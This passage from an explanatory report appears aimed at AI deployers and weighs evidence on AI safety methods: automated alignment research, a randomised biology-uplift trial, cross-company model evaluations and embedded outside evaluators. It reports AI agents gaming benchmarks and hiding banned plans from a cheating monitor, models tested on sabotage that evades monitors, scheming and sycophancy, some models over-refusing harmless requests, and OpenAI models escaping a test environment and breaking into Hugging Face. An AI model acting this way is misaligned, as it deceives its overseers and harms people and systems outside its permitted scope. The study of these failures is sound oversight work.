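A monitoring system based on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Only one flagged method, a resubmission that scored better by chance, reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported result. The true number of cheating attempts may be higher,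 because the monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing.

The audits also suggest that the winning methods were little better than methods from the middle of the ranking. For deception, the winner's audit score of 5.7 was no better than the middle method's 5.4. For prompt injection, the winner achieved a 6.6-point improvement and the middle method achieved 6.2. Scores at the top of the ranking could have been inflated, or the methods could have suited the benchmarks but not the audits. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

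An earlier Anthropic study, from April 2026, shows how much difference a fresh test can make. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days.

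The agents in that study could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, and some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues conclude that their test set had in effect become part of development, and recommend trying such methods on entirely new datasets. They moved two methods from chat data to mathematics and programming, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made programming results worse.

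### The comparison with human researchers

In the August study, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research competed against the agents. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven.

The comparison favored the agents over the human researchers. The researchers submitted ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents could test a method, read the score and revise the method. Each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while humans submitted at most seven ideas for any failure. A human idea that failed the capability check also scored zero, even if a small adjustment might have let it pass. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and improved every benchmark.

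One of Anthropic's charts makes the automated researchers' lead look even larger. For deception, it shows them closing 85% of the gap and the human researchers closing 20%. But the 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. When Anthropic compares the best automated method with the best human one, the automated method is only 20% better.

On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero, the five agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea, which had not been tested beforehand. A fair test would compare the agents' first ideas with the human ones, or let the human researchers revise theirs. Chen and colleagues see the result as a case for dividing the work, not as a direct comparison. In their view, people would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine those methods.

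Cost is a separate argument for the agents. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the graphics processors. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. A laboratory that only wants a good method might prefer the agents even if people would do better under equal conditions.

The researchers also ran a better-controlled comparison. They started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one. Agents given an idea had to implement it before they could change or abandon it. The two groups had the same target models, rules and number of runs on each failure, and they reached similar scores. Repeating the runs was important because, in other experiments, two runs with the same set-up could differ more than runs with different set-ups.

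The agents still drew on human ideas. Both groups began by reading published research, and in the main sycophancy run, 98% of the methods followed one published technique. The comparison shows only that an extra idea from an experienced researcher made no clear difference, and there could still be a modest benefit that an average over 30 runs didn't reveal.

In April, Wen and colleagues found that agents did much better when each one started in a different direction, but they compared only one team with such directions to one without. In August, Chen and colleagues tested something similar with seven teams of each kind. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help, and the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. This result is based on more runs, but the agents started from specific proposals rather than the deliberately vague directions used in April.

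### From small models to production

Searching on small models takes little compute, but a laboratory needs a method that works on the model it releases. In the April study, Wen and colleagues applied one of their agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within noise. They suspect that a better way of extracting the model's preferences might have helped, so the result is weak evidence that the method cannot work at that scale, but it would have given a deployer no reason to adopt the method.

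Anthropic calls the method it transferred to Sonnet 4 the agents' "most effective", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that Anthropic had tried the best one. But according to the full report, that method scored 0.78 on the small model, well below the top-scoring method's 0.97. It is unknown whether the top-scoring method would have done better on Sonnet 4.

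The August study reports a much better result on a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

It would be easy to conclude that the problem of transfer had been solved between April and August, but the two experiments tested different things:

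| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agents developed the method | A small open model with 4 billion parameters | The early Opus 4.8 checkpoint itself |
| Where the researchers measured the result | Claude Sonnet 4 | The same checkpoint |
| Candidates tried on the production model | One idea | More than 50 sets of training data |
| Test | A held-out evaluation | The audit that the agent was optimising |
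| Result | +0.5 points, within the noise | 65% of the gap closed, compared with 72% for the released model |

The August result suggests that agents can find useful training data when they work directly on the model that needs it. That work did not involve transferring anything from a small model to a large one, so the evidence that methods transfer between models still comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters.

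The 65% is also probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of more than 50 scores on the same audit that the agent was trying to improve. The released model's 72% was not selected from these candidates. A new audit with scenarios not used in the search would make the comparison fairer. The researchers did reject candidates that increased over-refusal or made the model more likely to recognise a test, which rules out two of the easiest ways to raise the score.

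Anthropic adds that the winning data, just over 2,000 examples, made the method about 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. But the ratio compares work of different scope, because the agent worked on ten failures that the audit measures, while production training has to address those and many more that the audit doesn't measure. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training on other tasks, which a model usually goes through before release.

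A deployer should therefore ask which model a supplier developed its method on and which model it measured the result on. If the pharmacy chain's supplier developed its safety training on a small model but sells a chatbot built on a large one, the chain needs a comparison of the large model before and after the training.

### What outsiders can repeat

Outsiders can repeat much of the work on small models. Both research teams have published their code, and the main August experiments use open models and public benchmarks. Training one method takes about half an hour on a single graphics processor, so a university group could retrain a reported method, test it on new questions and check whether instruction-following still drops. Repeating a whole search would be less exact, because the agents run on a model that Anthropic controls and no two searches are alike.

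Outsiders could also replace some of the AI models that did the checking. In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and conducted and judged the audits. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems with shared weights or training data may make related mistakes, so agreement between their results can be weaker evidence than it seems. If three independent checks each miss a flaw 10% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if they always fail together, they will miss it 10% of the time, the same as a single check. A judge model from another developer would probably share fewer of Claude's blind spots.

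Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute are mainly concerned with research that has no clear measure of success, such as judging whether a whole body of evidence shows that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly to avoid this difficulty, and accept that their results may not extend to such research.

Outsiders cannot verify the production results, because only Anthropic has the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint and the training system it used for Sonnet 4. They can audit the released Opus 4.8 with Petri, but they cannot confirm the 72% reported for it, because that percentage depends on the early checkpoint's baseline score. If Anthropic published the raw audit scores and the exact audit instructions, outsiders could at least check the released model's score.

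## A randomised trial with people: the 2025 wet-lab study

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting biology tasks. About half of them had access to AI models. The trial measured whether that access helps novices in a laboratory, not whether a safety method works. It is useful to a deployer because it is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns participants to conditions by chance so that the groups differ systematically only in the condition. It gives a good idea of what such evidence offers and what it takes to produce.

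### What the trial found

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave another 76 people internet access without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory and received goals but no instructions. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

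The primary endpoint, the result the researchers chose in advance to answer their main question, was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. The trial found no significant benefit from AI (p = 0.76).

Other results favoured the AI group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

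Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They had not planned this analysis before the trial. They estimated that people with AI succeed about 1.4 times as often on a typical task as people without it. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the same model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

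### Why a non-significant result is not proof of no effect

Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to distinguish a useless tool from a moderately useful one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (Its upper limit matches the post-hoc one by coincidence.) AI access could therefore have done anything from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

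Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants on the assumption that AI would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%. The tasks were much harder than they expected. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

Even 2.62 times 6.6% is only about 17%, below the 27% of the AI group that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted would finish. A laboratory could reasonably conclude that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but not that the models added no risk. The researchers' summary that AI "did not substantially increase" completion holds only if a doubling does not count as substantial.

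The choice of endpoint matters as much as the number of participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also compared novices with and without AI, but on biology tasks done on a screen. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On-screen tasks cost less and produce more successes, but they leave out the manual work, which seems to be where many novices fail. A deployer who saw only this study would get a very different impression of the danger from one who saw only the wet-lab study.

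### What the design rules out

An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using random numbers published by NIST, so the staff could not steer promising people into a particular group. If participants had chosen for themselves, the most confident might have chosen the AI group, and their success would have looked like an effect of the models. Random assignment removes this kind of confounding, even for differences that nobody thought to measure.

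Randomly assigned groups can still diverge later. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them in the main analysis as not having finished. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells (79.7% versus 62.5%). But people who persist for eight weeks with AI may differ from those who persist without it, so this comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment.

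The same result shows why a team has to choose its main outcome before seeing the data. The trial produced success rates for five tasks, partial milestones, completion times and two ways of counting participants. A team free to choose among these afterwards could have announced that AI raises success by 17 percentage points. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before participants began, and their detailed analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. They made some changes, including lowering the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, but they still did not know the groups, so they could not have chosen that change to favour one of them.

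Blinded scoring protects against a judge who expects or wants a particular result. In this trial, two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups together, so the assessors did not know who had used AI. Instruments did much of the measuring, but a chatbot's answers usually need human judgement, so blinding matters more in chatbot evaluations. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians rated the safety of conversations without knowing which group they came from. They rated 96.4% of sessions positively in the control group and 93.7% with the new feature, a difference that was not significant.

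The participants in the wet-lab trial knew whether they had access to AI, and their expectations may have affected how hard they tried. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such studies, reports that hiding an AI model from its users is often infeasible. A safeguard is easier to hide, at least until it blocks a request.

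A deployer can check these protections only if the report describes them. Medicine has standard checklists for describing trials, SPIRIT for the plan and CONSORT for the results. The CONSORT-AI extension includes details such as the version of the algorithm. Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT and published their analysis code. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the medical checklists assume a treatment that stays the same, and propose 33 guidelines for AI trials. These include choosing a single primary outcome, blinding graders, recording harms in every group, and disclosing support from AI companies. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves trials.

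Kelly and colleagues propose that new claims about AI's effects meet a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05, to reduce false alarms. This could backfire in safety research, because the stricter threshold makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect unless it has far more participants. When the question is whether a model helps people make weapons, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm.

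Disclosure also matters for the wet-lab trial. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum helped fund it, and staff from several AI companies helped with the design and operations. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, but two funders each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

### Testing a safeguard with three groups

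To test a safeguard in this way, researchers would assign people at random to a model with the safeguard, the same model without it, or no model at all. The following made-up results show why all three groups are useful:

| Group | Share completing a harmful task |
|---|---|
| No AI | 10% |
| AI without the safeguard | 30% |
| AI with the safeguard | 14% |

The unprotected model adds 20 percentage points to the success rate and the safeguard removes 16 of them, leaving 4 points of extra risk compared with no AI. Without the no-AI group, a deployer would know that the safeguard roughly halved successes but not that it removed most of the risk the model added. By the sample-size formula for separate groups, detecting the 16-point benefit takes about 80 people per group, but detecting the remaining 4 points takes about 800. A trial could therefore show that a safeguard helps without establishing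 how much risk remains.

The wet-lab trial already had two of these groups, since its models ran without safety classifiers. A third group with the classifiers on would have taught the researchers little about prevention, because the unprotected models produced no measurable increase in completion for a safeguard to remove.

Ethics limits this design more than statistics does. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon with an unprotected model, and they cannot recruit the people they are most worried about. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials, kept the tasks unconnected, and obtained approval from an ethics board. But a classifier that blocks questions about weapons may not block questions about a harmless stand-in. The researchers would have to train a version that treats the stand-in as forbidden. Anthropic's method of training classifiers from a written list of topics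 should allow this, but the trial would then test the training method rather than the exact classifier that customers get.

A trial with vulnerable users is a problem if one group goes without protection. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* describes a mental-health chatbot with an AI supervisor and a separate risk-assessment component, and for ethical reasons tests it on simulated conversations instead of patients in crisis. A trial with real patients could compare a new safeguard with the existing one, so that nobody goes without protection, but the difference would probably be smaller than in a comparison with no safeguard, and harder to detect.

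### Whether anyone has run such a trial

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the medical database PubMed found no randomised trial of a deployed safeguard against dangerous misuse. A wider search might find one, and a laboratory may have run one privately. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, three were unlikely ever to be published because of commercial or security concerns.

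An education experiment comes closest to the three-group design. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied school students practising mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students in Turkey had an ordinary chatbot, an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. Another version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that practice results improved by 48% with the chatbot and 127% with the tutor. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss.

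The experiment could measure that protection only because some students went without it, which was defensible because the harm was mild. Like many safeguards, the tutor had more than one component. It included material from teachers as well as the rule about hints, so the experiment could measure only their combined effect.

Trials of safeguards are also feasible in health. Woebot Health, which makes a mental-health app, ran an exploratory randomised trial of a way to use generative AI safely. In their paper on the trial, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), who all worked for the company, report that nobody had rigorously evaluated such an approach before. Researchers in this field also need to agree on what counts as an adverse event, because a trial cannot have a pre-stated safety endpoint without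 such a definition. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of earlier studies, found that none of them defined the term.

### Small samples, unskilled users and changing models

The wet-lab trial was large for its kind. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their paper had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The two sources agree about the practical problems, but they are not fully independent, because two of the wet-lab researchers co-wrote that paper.

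One problem is that a trial measures the model and its users together. Participants in the wet-lab trial had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. People with more practice might have got more help, although those who used the models most did not do better at growing cells. In a trial of a safeguard, the relevant skill is getting round it. Almost any filter would look effective if tested on novices who give up after one refusal.

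The models may also change during the trial. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group GPT-5 at the start of the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Everyone in the group got them at the same time, so the comparison remained fair, but the trial tested a changing set of models. Unannounced changes are worse. Someone Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model had begun to refuse far more requests, though its name hadn't changed. In a trial of a safeguard, such a change would alter the treatment being tested. Researchers therefore need developers to keep a fixed version of the model and its filters available until the trial ends.

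A co-organiser of the wet-lab trial, writing for METR, puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and says it took four people more than a year. The co-organiser also estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so the trial's cost is not exceptional. But evaluators can rerun a benchmark on each new model without recruiting new participants, as they would have to for a new trial.

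Time is the greater obstacle for a laboratory. The last session took place on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, by which time Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. The METR account therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, to check whether the faster tests used for each release are reliable. If a trial revealed more danger than expected, the developer could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. This works only if the developer still controls the model, which it doesn't once it has published the weights.

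A deployer with many users can run a quicker trial of an ordinary filter. Paskov and colleagues suggest learning from gradual roll-outs, in which some users get a new system before others. The pharmacy chain could go further and randomly assign each conversation to the new filter or the current one. Pharmacists could then grade a sample from each group for dangerous answers and needless refusals, without knowing which filter was used. They should also be able to correct a dangerous answer quickly, whichever filter let it through.

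## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

The pharmacy chain can run a trial on its own customers, but it cannot inspect the company that built its chatbot's model and depends on outside evaluators to do so. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through a public interface. In 2026, both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Evaluators can now see more, but the companies still choose them and negotiate over what the evaluators may publish.

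### What the two companies tested in 2025

In the summer of 2025, each company ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

Both worked through the developer API, not through ChatGPT or the Claude app. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models that would have blocked the tests, so the results apply to the models with part of their usual protection removed.

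Anthropic relied mainly on an AI agent that invented scenarios from 250 starting instructions and held long conversations with each model. A Claude model then scored the conversations, usually without information about which model it was judging. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that no model was egregiously misaligned. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack or making drugs, when the operator's instructions encouraged it. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, but o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

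In the summary of its report, Anthropic says that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better. Later, it adds that o4-mini did worse on many measures in the conversations with the agent, including cooperation with misuse. A deployer who read only the summary could easily choose o4-mini without knowing about these worse results.

OpenAI (2025) reported mixed results for the Claude models:

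| Area | OpenAI's finding |
|---|---|
| Following the operator's instructions when a user contradicts them | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini, though scoring errors explain part of the gap |
| Avoiding false statements | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but gave more false answers |
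| Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off |

### Why OpenAI did not rank the models

OpenAI declined to treat these results as a ranking because each company had better access to its own models and knew them better. The companies had also made only minimal changes to tests designed for their own systems.

Such tests can favour either company's models. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found by searching for ones that worked on particular OpenAI models. Claude may have weaknesses that nobody had searched for, so OpenAI was not surprised that Claude did well.

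Anthropic's test harness put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage because it was designed for Claude and handled software tools in plain text instead of through OpenAI's own system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. In a separate test of whether a model can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded much more often, which made them look more dangerous. Anthropic attributes most of that difference to a setup that discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most.

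Readers also can't combine the two reports' results into one table, because Anthropic ran its scenario tests on Claude with extended reasoning switched off, while OpenAI usually left it on.

The jailbreak test shows how scoring errors can create a ranking of models. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, for a total of roughly 1,200 prompts. Its main score was the average resistance in the 10% of attempts that an automated grader rated most harmful. Suppose none of a model's 1,200 answers is harmful, but the grader wrongly marks 60 as completely harmful. The average over all answers would be 95%, but the main score would be only 50%, because the worst-rated 10% contains 120 answers, including all 60 mistakes.

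These errors were more common for the Claude models. In one test, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without breaking the law. The grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing outright but failed Opus 4 for recommending lawful criteria that apply equally to all applicants. After reading many such cases, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and o3 and o4-mini. Their conclusion is more believable because it removed most of an advantage for OpenAI's own models.

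Rivals have a reason to look hard for each other's faults, but each company also knew the other was about to publish results about its models. They exchanged findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings. A deployer can reasonably use the two reports as evidence that a behaviour occurs. Bowman and colleagues recommend reading the results of their hand-built scenarios this way, as proof that the models will misbehave for some prompts and not as a measure of how often they do. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had replaced its leading models with GPT-5.

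### Repeating a test, designing a new one and reviewing the reasoning

"An outside evaluator checked it" can describe three different kinds of work. The pharmacy chain might hire an evaluator for any of them:

| Work | Example | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the supplier's test | Run the same questions with and without the filter | Mistakes in running or reporting the test | Flaws in the questions or the judge |
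| Designing a new test | Ask about drug interactions that the supplier left out | Failures that the supplier did not look for | Errors in the supplier's original figures |
| Reviewing the reasoning | Examine the supplier's argument that its results justify using the filter with customers | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Evidence that is false or missing |

In the 2025 exchange, each company ran its own tests on the other's models, which had not been given those tests before. The tests could reveal unfamiliar problems, but could not show whether a particular figure in the other company's model report was right.

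Two months later, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) together with METR's independent review of its reasoning. The report argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. This claim rests on many pieces of evidence taken together, so no single test could settle it. A reviewer can find gaps in the argument, but still has to trust the developer's evidence unless the review includes access to the underlying records.

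### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an interface before release. Such tests reveal little about risks inside the company, where staff use AI agents for research and programming. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that independent evaluators should have access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Regulators already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

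METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The second followed an emergency in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI to investigate the models' behaviour. They had planned a two-day visit, but the work took six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The researchers noticed gaps in the records, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit.

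Even then, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their investigation shows that being on site does not guarantee access to the evidence, though it helped them because they could ask for missing records and come back for them.

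In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment, though Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's as ongoing. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before deciding what Faculty could see or how it would report.

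Later that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump has called "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the one-page text does not specify how evaluators should work. The companies can therefore settle access, payment and publication in private contracts.

Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators start by examining how the company monitors its internal agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators would have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. They would work continuously, because a review of last month's monitoring system may not apply to this month's.

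These assessments would focus on how developers use AI internally, so the pharmacy chain would learn very little from them about whether a chatbot built on Claude gives safe advice about medicines.

### Who decides what gets published

Amodei said in September that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

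Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI says that it does not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

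Anthropic distinguishes between old and new evaluators. If a new evaluator needs the company's approval for a report, a favourable report is weaker evidence, because the reader cannot know whether the company would have approved an unfavourable one.

An evaluator could carry a company's valuable methods to a competitor, so the parties have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, details of how a company trains its agents might help a rival and also explain why the agents misbehave.

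The Hugging Face report shows how a company can influence a report without a veto. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their text in response to its comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. This pressure comes from evaluators' need for access, so it would exist even without any payment.

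Two proposals would limit the company's influence. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body. The public would get a shorter statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations.

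Their proposal adds a useful level between the two for deployers, who would receive the findings relevant to their own systems but not the developer's trade secrets. The pharmacy chain could then learn how often the model gives wrong doses in its chatbot without learning how the developer trained the model. However, the oversight body that would read the full report does not yet exist in most places, so for now the chain would benefit more from detailed public reports.

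### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood. The researchers and the company give conflicting reasons for the dismissals.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked confidential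 information, which he denies. Wang said she was told the reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described. The company told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the violations were not limited to work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

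OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could affect outside evaluation. Evaluators need employees to explain systems and help find missing records, and those employees may now be unsure what they can safely say. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers warned of this effect and asked the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

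A written agreement on what staff may tell evaluators, made before an assessment begins, would protect both staff and the company. Staff would know the limits, and the company could point to a clear rule if someone broke it.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

The grades that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits are four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility |
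|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information that the company provides; conclusions mainly concern a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for developers of the most capable models |
| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements, because the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
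| AAL-3 | Less again, across the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very little; the auditor can rule out deception by the company large enough to change the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

The obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4 are technical and organisational. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the company has not hidden a model, records or a failed test. Interviews and documents cannot establish this if the company chooses whom the auditor interviews and which documents the auditor sees. Technical methods for checking a secret system without taking the developer's word may help, but Brundage and colleagues think these methods need research and early trials first.

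In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had far more access than someone testing a public model, and they noticed that records were missing. But they could have missed other gaps, so they still had to trust that the final set of records from OpenAI was complete enough to support their conclusions.

A high assurance level does not mean that a system is safe, because an AAL-2 audit could find good evidence that a company's safeguards are poor. A favourable conclusion from an AAL-1 audit could depend on the company's honesty. Deployers therefore need to know both the conclusion and the level.

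Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it remains valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The pharmacy chain should treat an audit of its chatbot as expired once the supplier replaces the underlying model.

### The case for and against company-paid evaluators

A developer that hires its own evaluators can give them access by contract and bring them in quickly. Speed matters because leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average. The developer also has an advantage in finding expertise, because few people can evaluate the most advanced systems and many of them have worked for or alongside the companies that build them. It is also arguably fairer for the company to pay for the checks than for its customers or the public to do so, because the company creates the risk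 and profits from the product.

The main objection is that an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they did not get the top rating. Investors relied on those ratings, which did not reflect the real risk. AI evaluators do not yet have the official status that rating agencies had, but the incentive is similar if a developer can choose among several evaluators.

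A paying company can also influence the result without asking for leniency. It can allow too little time, prevent publication, or restrict the evaluation to systems it expects to do well, in which case even an honest evaluator's accurate report would cover the wrong systems.

Most proposed remedies keep the companies' money but take away their control over how it is used:

| Problem | Proposed remedy | Remaining difficulty |
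|---|---|---|
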